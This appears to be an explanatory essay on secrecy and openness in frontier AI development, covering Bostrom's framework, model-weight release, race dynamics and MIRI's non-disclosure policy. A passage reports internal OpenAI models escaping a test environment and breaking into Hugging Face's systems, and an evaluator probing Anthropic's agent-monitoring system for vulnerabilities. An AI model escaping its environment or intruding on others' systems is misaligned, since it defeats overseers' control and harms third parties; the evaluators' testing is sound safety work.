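# Secrecy, openness and concealment in the development of superintelligent AI

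## What can be kept secret or made open, and from whom

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI at least as good as human experts at all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and people who worry about the consequences disagree about how much those companies should disclose. Some favour secrecy, because a published method helps careless developers as much as careful ones. Others favour open development, so that no small group has the technology to itself. A third group wants developers to reveal what their systems can do and how they have tested them for safety, but to guard the systems themselves.

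In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions who hold such AI use it for the common good. Solving one would not solve the other, since a tyrant could own a perfectly obedient superintelligence. Publication can also help with the political problem while making the control problem harder. Giving everyone the same algorithms makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but in Bostrom's view it also makes the race between developers closer, which leaves the leader less room to pause for safety work.

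Timing matters because of a possible intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. If one occurs, a lead of a few months at the start could grow into a very large one, and outsiders who learn of it late may have no time to respond. Developers already use their own models for some of this research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its staff reported working on average four times as productively with one of them, Mythos Preview, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

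### What a developer can publish or withhold

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". The dimensions are the different things that a developer can publish or keep back:

- source code, the programs that train and run a system;
- science, meaning the algorithms and research findings behind the code;
- data, the material from which a system learns;
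- safety techniques, the methods for testing a system and keeping it under control;
- capabilities, or what the developer's systems can do now and what it expects them to do soon;
- goals, along with the plans and governance of the organisation.

When Bostrom used "openness" without qualification, he meant prompt release of code and free publication of scientific ideas. He noted that even the most open laboratories were far from maximally open. For example, a laboratory could install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings, or hire out its employees to help other groups with similar work.

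His list does not include model weights as a separate item, though they have since become the most disputed one. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the system predicts text well, and they come to hold much of what it has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* contrasts two ways of handling the finished weights. The leading American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can converse with the models but not download them. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run such a model privately and adapt it to new tasks.

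Selling access to a model is easier to reverse than giving away its weights. A company that sells access can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, but it can't do this to people who run their own copies of the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded in 2026 that open-weight release of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

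People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what outsiders receive. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that even this definition does not require a developer to release the full training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about it. Most open-weight releases provide less than that. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) likens the weights to a finished artifact without its blueprint. Researchers who lack the data and the training procedure cannot check the developer's safety claims or fully explain why the model behaves as it does.

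A project can be open in some respects and closed in others. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights, which let outsiders run the model, and described its training methods, but it did not disclose the training data.

A developer can also release a model's code but withhold its trained weights. Meta did this with LLaMA, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts, so anyone who wanted a working copy needed data and a great deal of computing power to train one. The weights then leaked, which removed that barrier.

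Compute differs from everything on Bostrom's list because a chip can do only one person's work at a time, whereas code and ideas can be copied at almost no cost and used by many people at once. If every developer had the same algorithms, Bostrom reasoned, the main differences left between them would be compute and data. Influence over advanced AI would then follow existing wealth and power more closely, because money buys computing power and governments can to some extent control it. Openness about software therefore shifts the advantage towards whoever owns the most hardware, rather than putting everyone on an equal footing.

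Openness also varies by degree, often through licence terms and release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered its Kimi K3 model as a paid service in July 2026. It then released the weights, a technical report and parts of the software infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), found that the licence terms were stricter than those for the previous Kimi model. It also found that Alibaba, another Chinese developer, put a small version of one model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the large version. According to RedMonk, developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and their reasons for waiting have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement.

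### Audiences

Anything a company posts on its website reaches its competitors, its own government and foreign intelligence services on the same day. To inform only some of them, the company needs a contract, a secure channel or a statute, and the information stays restricted only while the recipients keep it confidential. Bostrom expected some developers to aim their disclosures at chosen audiences, and he expected people to object. Technocrats might fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, and might cite the European debate over genetically modified food as an example. Believers in direct democracy would answer that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

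Developers have the clearest commercial reason to keep secrets from rival firms. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues give the example of how a company divides its compute between models it uses internally and models it sells. Regulators could learn from that figure how far the company has automated its own research. Competitors could use it to infer the company's strategy, and a sharp move towards internal use might push them to speed up too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose giving the public a rounded or normalised summary, and giving the detail to regulators and to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

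California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish on their websites a framework describing how they manage the risks of their most advanced models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records act, so officials can know of a risk that the public cannot look up.

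Elsewhere governments depend more on a developer's goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of companies' safety policies, quotes one developer as saying it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer decides which information is relevant and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

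Outside evaluators can see confidential material and tell the public what they concluded from it. How much they see varies, and government testers sometimes get access that no customer can buy. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Kimi K3 with closed American models. They tested the American models with the safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability, whereas the public versions have those safeguards on.

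Other evaluators have worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so even on site they saw only part of the evidence.

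Foreign states know what the public knows, plus whatever their spies can collect, and they have the most reason to doubt that it is complete. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still wonder whether China has a secret advantage that the tests miss. Qian thinks this fear rests largely on misread evidence. It is still hard to dispel by publishing more, because a government hiding its best system could publish the same test scores as one hiding nothing.

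### Existence, methods and capabilities

A project might try to hide that it exists, how it works, or how capable its systems are, and each requires a different kind of concealment.

Hiding an AI project's existence is mostly an option for states. A covert project is one whose existence its owners conceal from other states or from inspectors. A company with millions of customers cannot hide that it builds AI, although it may be able to hide a particular training run or model. Hiding a project is difficult because large amounts of compute need chips, buildings and electricity.

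Developers can hide their methods from satellites more easily than from competitors. These methods include the algorithms, the choice of data and many small training decisions, and employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads. Bostrom noted that staff and interns who change employers spread ideas between laboratories even if nobody publishes them.

A developer can conceal a model's capabilities by not releasing the model. It can still use the model inside its own organisation, which is called internal deployment, and so benefit from a system that outsiders have never tested. A developer can also disclose a model's capabilities without releasing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased model stronger than its Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

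Revealing methods and revealing capabilities can have opposite political effects. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to take over a leading project, because officials could see when and where to step in. Openness about science and code might make nationalisation less likely, since the work would spread across many groups and countries and leave less for any one government to seize.

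### Practice in late 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that most leading developers worked with a high though not maximal degree of openness, and that OpenAI had openness built into its brand. Today the strongest publicly available models are closed. Meta, which did much to popularise open weights, has moved to a closed model, while OpenAI offers some open-weight models but reserves its best for controlled access. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and estimates of how far they trail the closed frontier range from about three months to about eight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open-weight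 model, Amazon's Ergo. The gap also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) estimated the general lag at four months in May and the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when it tested the model in April.

These comparisons use models available to the testers, and, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The leading laboratories hold stronger models than they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes such systems, drawing on more than two dozen sources. *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of that reporting, says they are far more capable than the public versions. It also says that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician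 present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians who study these results cannot use the models that helped produce them.

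## The case for secrecy

The best argument for keeping code and methods closed is that publishing them helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leading developer less time for safety work. Its supporters expect that whoever first builds superintelligence will need a period of safety work near the end of development, and that only a developer well ahead of its rivals will have time for one. Bostrom set out this reasoning most fully and applied it to source code, algorithms and research findings, but he wanted developers to share their safety techniques.

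### How shared methods tighten the race

When developers keep their methods secret, each must rediscover what the others have found, which favours large groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For *n* researchers who pool their findings, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have every idea, and this ratio grows with *k*.

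If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea in the time available, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group finds all three with a probability of 25% and the individual with a probability below 0.1%, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. If others have already published two of the three, the group's chance is 63% and the individual's is 10%, which is much closer to the ratio of their sizes. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it gives a reason to expect that publication brings the many small and late teams into contention.

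With more teams near the front, the leader loses the option of pausing. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works, which could happen if the method depends on details of the finished system. A developer two years ahead can take those six months and keep its lead, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead, and perhaps any influence over what follows, to a team that skipped the work.

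A close race also prevents the leader from accepting a safety measure that makes its system perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, the slow version would lose to a faster rival. A frontrunner with a long lead could use it until researchers found a way to remove the handicap or governments agreed to stop anyone from launching the faster kind.

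Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Safety researchers tend to publish anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up the rest of the field more than it would speed up safety work. Bostrom gave this argument less weight because he doubted that a little more openness would change the pace much.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, called for a lead of at least one year and preferably two in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He expected that for a year or more, the first project could not trust its system with its most important task, preventing others from building something catastrophic. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards and run the system at full power. Even without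 the code, he guessed, a rival who learned the key ideas could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. Yudkowsky presented these figures as expectations and did not derive them.

### The weakest link

The number of teams able to build superintelligence affects the chance that all of them will wait for adequate safeguards. If each team has a 90% chance of waiting, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them wait is 73% with three teams, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. With ten teams, each would need about a 97% chance of waiting for the overall chance to be 73%.

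Dangerous findings can be published even when every team means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on personal judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough. Likewise, if five laboratories hold the same dangerous finding, it stays secret only if even the least cautious of them chooses not to publish.

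The calculation treats the teams as independent, but they are not. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and in many cases answer to the same government. Suppose that half the time the evidence of danger is clear, and each team waits with a probability of 99%. The other half of the time the evidence is unclear, and each waits with a probability of 81%. Each team's average probability of waiting is still 90%, but the chance that all ten wait is now 51% instead of 35%. If the teams always made the same decision, that chance would be 90% for any number of teams.

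A closer race can also lower each team's 90% chance of waiting, because a team that expects to be overtaken has less reason to wait. If the figure falls to 80%, the chance that all ten wait drops to 11%. A later section covers formal models used to estimate how strongly a closer race tempts teams not to wait.

Careful reasoners might do better than the arithmetic suggests. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that rational agents who care only about the outcome are not in equilibrium if they all act only on their own impressions. One agent's restraint makes a difference only if everyone else is also holding back, and their restraint is evidence that the step is a bad idea. But companies racing to build AI also care who wins, so this correction probably helps less with them than with cautious academics.

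A team counts in the calculation only if it could finish during the leader's pause, so a rival a year behind does not threaten a six-month delay. Secrecy can limit the number of teams close enough to finish in that time. It does little to make any team more willing to wait, which would be the purpose of a law or treaty.

### A careful developer and a careless one

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, and Altman said that the new laboratory would make its work available to everyone. Within days the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with a story about two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and would skip the tests, which is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. Alexander had hoped that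 the best researchers would see the stakes and give Dr. Good the advantage by joining that side. But if Dr. Good posts the plans online while still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on. Alexander concluded that publication allows "the most careless person in the world" to determine the speed of AI research.

OpenAI's founders feared that a single company would monopolise AI. Alexander answered that governments tend to notice companies that are becoming too powerful, and that even a world run by Google would be a smaller disaster than human extinction.

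Alexander says the essay's conclusion depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI so sudden that nobody has time to adjust. He grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. He bases his case for a hard takeoff on evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears and only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. Once researchers have AI at the level of a cow, he guesses, they might reach human level mainly by simulating more neurons. They would then learn little about the strong system from testing the weak one.

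Alexander pictured a hard takeoff as a machine going from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to having proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. AI has instead improved steadily over several years, so the takeoff has so far been much gentler than he feared. An intelligence explosion could still make the later stages abrupt, since it depends on AI systems doing the research, not on their resembling brains.

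Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted the core of Alexander's argument in an email quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Sutskever wrote that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes things easy for an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

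Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread before the final stage anyway, so it gives up little by publishing early. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. Closing may also be harder than opening, in which case a laboratory that starts closed keeps more options.

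### The simple trick

Secrecy is most valuable if advanced AI depends on one compact idea. Ben Goertzel develops the open-source AI project OpenCog and favours openness. But in *Transparent AGI* (2016) he accepts that if a fairly simple design gave anyone who "knows the trick" dramatically better performance than everything before it, there would be a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, provided that one trusted the group that had it. He writes that the argument also depends on, among other things, how much hardware the system needs and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out.

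Goertzel rejects the premise that there would be a single secret to guard, because he expects the first powerful AGI to combine many software components and to emerge from years of incremental work. He also expects the pieces to leak out as staff change jobs. A later section covers how well companies keep such secrets.

If the premise does hold, openness could help produce the monopoly it was meant to prevent. Bostrom describes a world in which hardware is already plentiful and one last algorithmic idea sets off an intelligence explosion. If everything up to that idea is public, a handful of people could supply it and end up in control of the future.

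The record so far fits Goertzel's expectation better. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, so no developer appears to have found a trick that left everyone else far behind for long. But this comparison covers only public models, and a laboratory that had found such a trick would have strong reason to keep the resulting models private.

### MIRI's experiment with non-disclosure

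In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the possible misuse of AI, at a time when researchers routinely posted their papers online for free.

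MIRI was not close to building advanced AI, but it worried that its research might help others do so. It was working on what it called deconfusion, which lets people think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares could not tell in advance what such work would be good for. It might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot mislead the user. This makes calculations safer but not faster. It might also turn out like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. In the first case MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible, but in the second, publication might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Soares thought this uncertainty justified delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

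Soares also argued that researchers who knew they would publish tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, which could rule out many of the deepest ones. The evidence is participants' own reports that they thought more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares expected the policy to substantially hurt hiring, fundraising and outside feedback, but he predicted that on balance it would speed the research up considerably.

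Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had tried to find new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of adjusting weights used to train today's models. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it partly because progress was too slow, and he could not say whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other work was still undisclosed by default. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

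We can learn little from these failures about whether secrecy slowed the research, since nobody knows how it would have gone in public. They do show a drawback that Soares had not listed, which is that outsiders can't learn from a closed project's failure. A critic complained in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or why it had or hadn't worked. The benefit of secrecy is harder to see. The powerful systems that companies went on to build came from gradient descent and enormous amounts of compute, the approach MIRI was trying to avoid, so its withheld ideas may never have been very dangerous. Soares had allowed for this in 2018, when he wrote that if existing methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's insights were less likely to influence how anyone got there.

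In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In terms of the weakest-link calculation, it stopped trying to keep ideas from careless teams and tried to make every team wait instead.

### Replies

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so no lone Dr. Amoral could build it from downloaded plans. He also doubted that a hard takeoff was likely. The winner of the race would already be using its hardware fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for a sudden leap, and gaining knowledge by interacting with the world takes time. He concluded that early systems would be conspicuous, and that governments backed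 by a public hostile to secret projects could find and stop them.

Hibbard was right that the leading AI systems would not be built in a garage, since the companies at the front train their best models in enormous data centres. But this only limits the number of teams, and the weakest-link problem arises even with a few. If three teams each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 27%. Published methods can also lower the hardware requirement, because some research shows how to get the same result with less compute. And the requirement applies to training a model, so once a developer releases the finished weights, others can use the model without meeting it.

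His other question, how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good, is harder to answer. Every version of the case for secrecy assumes that the people who keep the secret are more careful than the people they keep it from. Bostrom allowed that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do well to keep others out, but he warned in a footnote that most groups will see themselves that way whether or not they are. Yudkowsky listed six requirements for a good project, including closed research, a trustworthy chain of command, and a leader who really understood how difficult it is to make AI safe. He wrote in 2017 that no existing project came close to meeting all six. Someone who accepts his whole list can therefore agree that a good project should be closed and still have no reason to want the existing ones closed.

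The last reply is that the race is already close, and the pressure Bostrom described already exists, even though the strongest American models are closed. A LessWrong contributor complained in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had intensified the race just by becoming a credible rival to Google's DeepMind, apart from the results it shared. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason in almost the same words as Alexander's essay, saying that if one developer paused while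 others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

A supporter of secrecy can fairly answer that open code would make the race closer still, and Anthropic's policy supports Bostrom's premise that a lead makes development safer. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. At present that would not be long, because a six-month pause would last about twice as long as Raschka's 93-day gap to the best open-weight model, unless the leaders' unreleased models are much further ahead.

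Anthropic makes a second promise that could not take effect under total secrecy. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with models of this kind can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it does. It could get that evidence only if its rivals let it see how they keep their systems safe.

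## The case for open development

Advocates of open development doubt that a closed project would stay as careful or as competent as the case for secrecy requires. An early version of their argument appeared during the Cold War in *The Weapon of Openness*, by the engineering professor Kantrowitz (1989). He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz conceded that publishing military research also helps the enemy, but he claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from publication than its adversaries do.

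### How secrecy wears down an organisation

Kantrowitz's main concern was how organisations correct their mistakes. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at conferences and in journals, but inside a secret project the side with more political influence wins the dispute. Secrecy also holds back new ideas, because an inventor usually has to win supporters outside a hierarchy before anyone inside will listen. Kantrowitz thought these problems mattered little for small, predictable improvements and most for large advances, where nobody can plan what researchers will discover.

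An AI company could easily acquire cherished errors of this kind. If its managers have told investors that their best model is safe, an employee who finds otherwise puts a great deal of money at risk, and outsiders who might support the employee cannot see the evidence.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order that forbade officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes, and Kantrowitz took its prohibitions as a list of what people actually use secrecy for. He called corruption "a progressive disease" because whenever someone gets away with abusing secrecy, colleagues learn that it works and is safe, so the abuse spreads.

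Kantrowitz thought the abuse of secrecy develops gradually, like a progressive disease, and this was how he explained the successes of wartime secrecy. The United States set up new scientific organisations at the start of the Second World War, and he thought the people they recruited would not have tolerated such abuses. He believed the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed system of secrecy.

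Kantrowitz's best example came from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had objected to open academic research on codes. The NSA feared that a handful of mathematicians would show other countries that their codes were weak, or invent codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that this fear assumed that foreign governments, despite their secret efforts, would miss what a few people working in public would find. If so, the NSA might be missing things too. He proposed "uncoupled" open programmes, in which academics would study the same subjects as classified projects without using their secrets.

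The NSA's record is also evidence against Kantrowitz's view. By the mid-1970s, after more than twenty years of secret work, the agency knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academics did not publish until about 1990. Those twenty years were long enough for the harm he described to appear. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, and many do it well for decades. The main question is whether the harm from secrecy grows with time or stays at a steady level that a project might reasonably accept. Kantrowitz asserted that it grows but gave little evidence.

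Even if he was right, his exception for emergencies may suit the defenders of secrecy, who mainly want secrecy for the last stage before superintelligence, which could be short. But he made the exception for new organisations whose staff had not yet learned to abuse secrecy, so it would not cover a company that had kept secrets for years before that stage.

### The 2016 petition

In March 2016 Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel, whose replies to the case for secrecy appear in the previous section, launched a petition with three colleagues. In *Transparent AI*, Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues asked signatories to agree that open development was the best option "for the future of humanity and other sentient beings". In an accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues argued that computer scientists around the world could search open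 systems for faults, as they do with the Linux operating system. If a group that had fallen behind in the race risked public safety to catch up, the public would find out and could act. They also argued that people who knew about military uses of AI could press for treaties like those banning biological and chemical weapons, and that programmers in poor countries could adapt open systems to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find this profitable.

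Hibbard worried most about manipulation. Many internet services are free because advertisers and political campaigns pay to influence their users. He expected future AI to slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, which people could resist only if they knew about it. As an example of what companies do behind trade secrecy, he cited Volkswagen, which had misrepresented what its emissions software did.

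Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could watch the few institutions that could afford to build the first systems. He thought these institutions would use the profits to extend their lead, and he did not expect openness to give everyone an equally powerful AI.

Goertzel argued that openness changes what people build. In *Transparent AGI* he granted that any particular finished system might be safer with a well-chosen group, but developers choose between open and closed work long before they have a finished system. He expected that a large and varied community with no product to sell would notice risks that a company's staff would overlook because of commercial goals. He thought openness might make a malicious group more likely to get hold of AGI, but would also make accidents less likely among people with good or merely narrow intentions. He admitted that his case was not conclusive.

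Companies with enormous budgets, rather than volunteer communities, built the leading systems, so nobody has tested Goertzel's prediction about what a large open project would produce. The petitioners had complained that closed development already had far more money, computing power and staff.

In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked supporters to circulate it. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna replied that the petition combined two separate demands. She thought it very important for the public to know what people use AI for and how it works, but open-sourcing advanced AI seemed dangerous to her because laypeople could do harm with faulty code and bad actors could use code that lacked safeguards against misuse. Hibbard later answered in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that algorithms alone give bad actors little advantage, because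 they also need data about the world and the interactions needed to gather it would expose them. This answer fits language models poorly, since developers can collect much of the text they need from the web without attracting attention.

### More eyes on the code

The petitioners' comparison with Linux resembles an earlier argument on the forum LessWrong. In *Self-improving AGI* (2011), a contributor who feared a public backlash proposed that an international group should develop AGI semi-covertly and play down what it could become. A commenter answered that almost all code contains mistakes, and that the number falls when more people can read it. For this reason cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. Secret teams also cannot warn each other, so if one discovers that a promising design would produce a hostile AI, another may keep working on it. The commenter imagined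 three teams, each with an insight that on its own yields an AI that only seems friendly, and thought they would do much better by combining their insights.

This argument assumes a hard takeoff like the one Alexander feared, in which developers could not correct the first version after release and would have to find its faults beforehand. Alexander would answer that while the extra readers are still looking for faults, one of them may run the code.

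Extra readers help more when they can see a fault by looking. Programmers can read an operating system's source code line by line, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and a person learns almost nothing from reading those billions of numbers. Outsiders therefore have to experiment on the model, which is easier if they have the weights. They also need to know what data it was trained on, which developers rarely disclose in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

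In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation acknowledges that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, but says that this also lets people fix them. He was responding to Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, who had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". One reason a model is harder to fix than Linux is that most people who run Linux want the security patch, while someone who downloaded a model because its safeguards are weak will keep the old version.

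Bostrom suspected that outside scrutiny helps safety work more than it helps work on making AI more capable, because people deceive themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works. A developer who overestimates a system's abilities soon finds out when it fails a task, but one who overestimates its safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. This leaves optimism and groupthink more room to distort judgements of safety. The difference matters because openness also lets outsiders make a system more capable, and if it sped up both kinds of work equally, it would give safety no advantage.

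He added that safety benefits everybody, so outsiders may be more willing than a company to work on it. But he noted in a footnote that volunteers might find it more fun, or better for their reputations, to make systems more powerful.

The METR employee who found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring system provided the kind of outside scrutiny Bostrom had in mind. But Anthropic obtained that scrutiny by giving one outsider access, without publishing its code or weights, so the case supports outside scrutiny more clearly than it supports openness to everyone.

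### Does openness spread power?

OpenAI's founders made a different case for openness. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Elon Musk said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have an AI superpower. Sam Altman compared this with ordinary life, where most people are good and together restrain the few who are not. He thought many AIs would stop an occasional bad actor more reliably than a single, far more powerful AI would.

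We can use Bostrom's simple model from the previous section to test the claim that openness spreads power. Suppose this time that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of 0.02 a year, everyone has five years, and the group has twenty members. The table shows how the odds change with the number of unpublished ideas. The last column is for twenty researchers who work separately and share nothing.

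| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher finds all | Group of twenty finds all | Group's advantage over the lone researcher | At least one of twenty separate researchers finds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 86% | 9 times | 86% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 75% | 83 times | 17% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 65% | 750 times | 1.7% |

When three ideas are missing, the group has a great advantage because its members can combine what they find, while researchers working separately must each find all three. If others publish two of the ideas, only one is left and there is nothing to combine, so twenty separate researchers are together as likely as the group to produce the AI. Publishing every idea but the last therefore removes the benefit of belonging to a large organisation, although each person's own chance is still small.

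That is good news for people who mainly fear that one large company will monopolise AI, but the winner might be a handful of people whom nobody chose or oversees. Bostrom thought that governments and large corporations might represent the public's existing wealth and political power better than a "guy in a garage" would.

All this assumes that hardware is plentiful. If it is scarce, a lone researcher who finds the last idea needed cannot use it, and influence goes to whoever owns the chips. Bostrom thought this might spread power more widely than secrecy would, because one company is more likely to make a decisive discovery in private than to own most of the world's computers. Today's leading systems need vast data centres, which makes scarcity the more realistic case for now. Published ideas then mainly help organisations that can afford to use them, so openness does more to keep one large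 developer from gaining a monopoly than to give ordinary people any control.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

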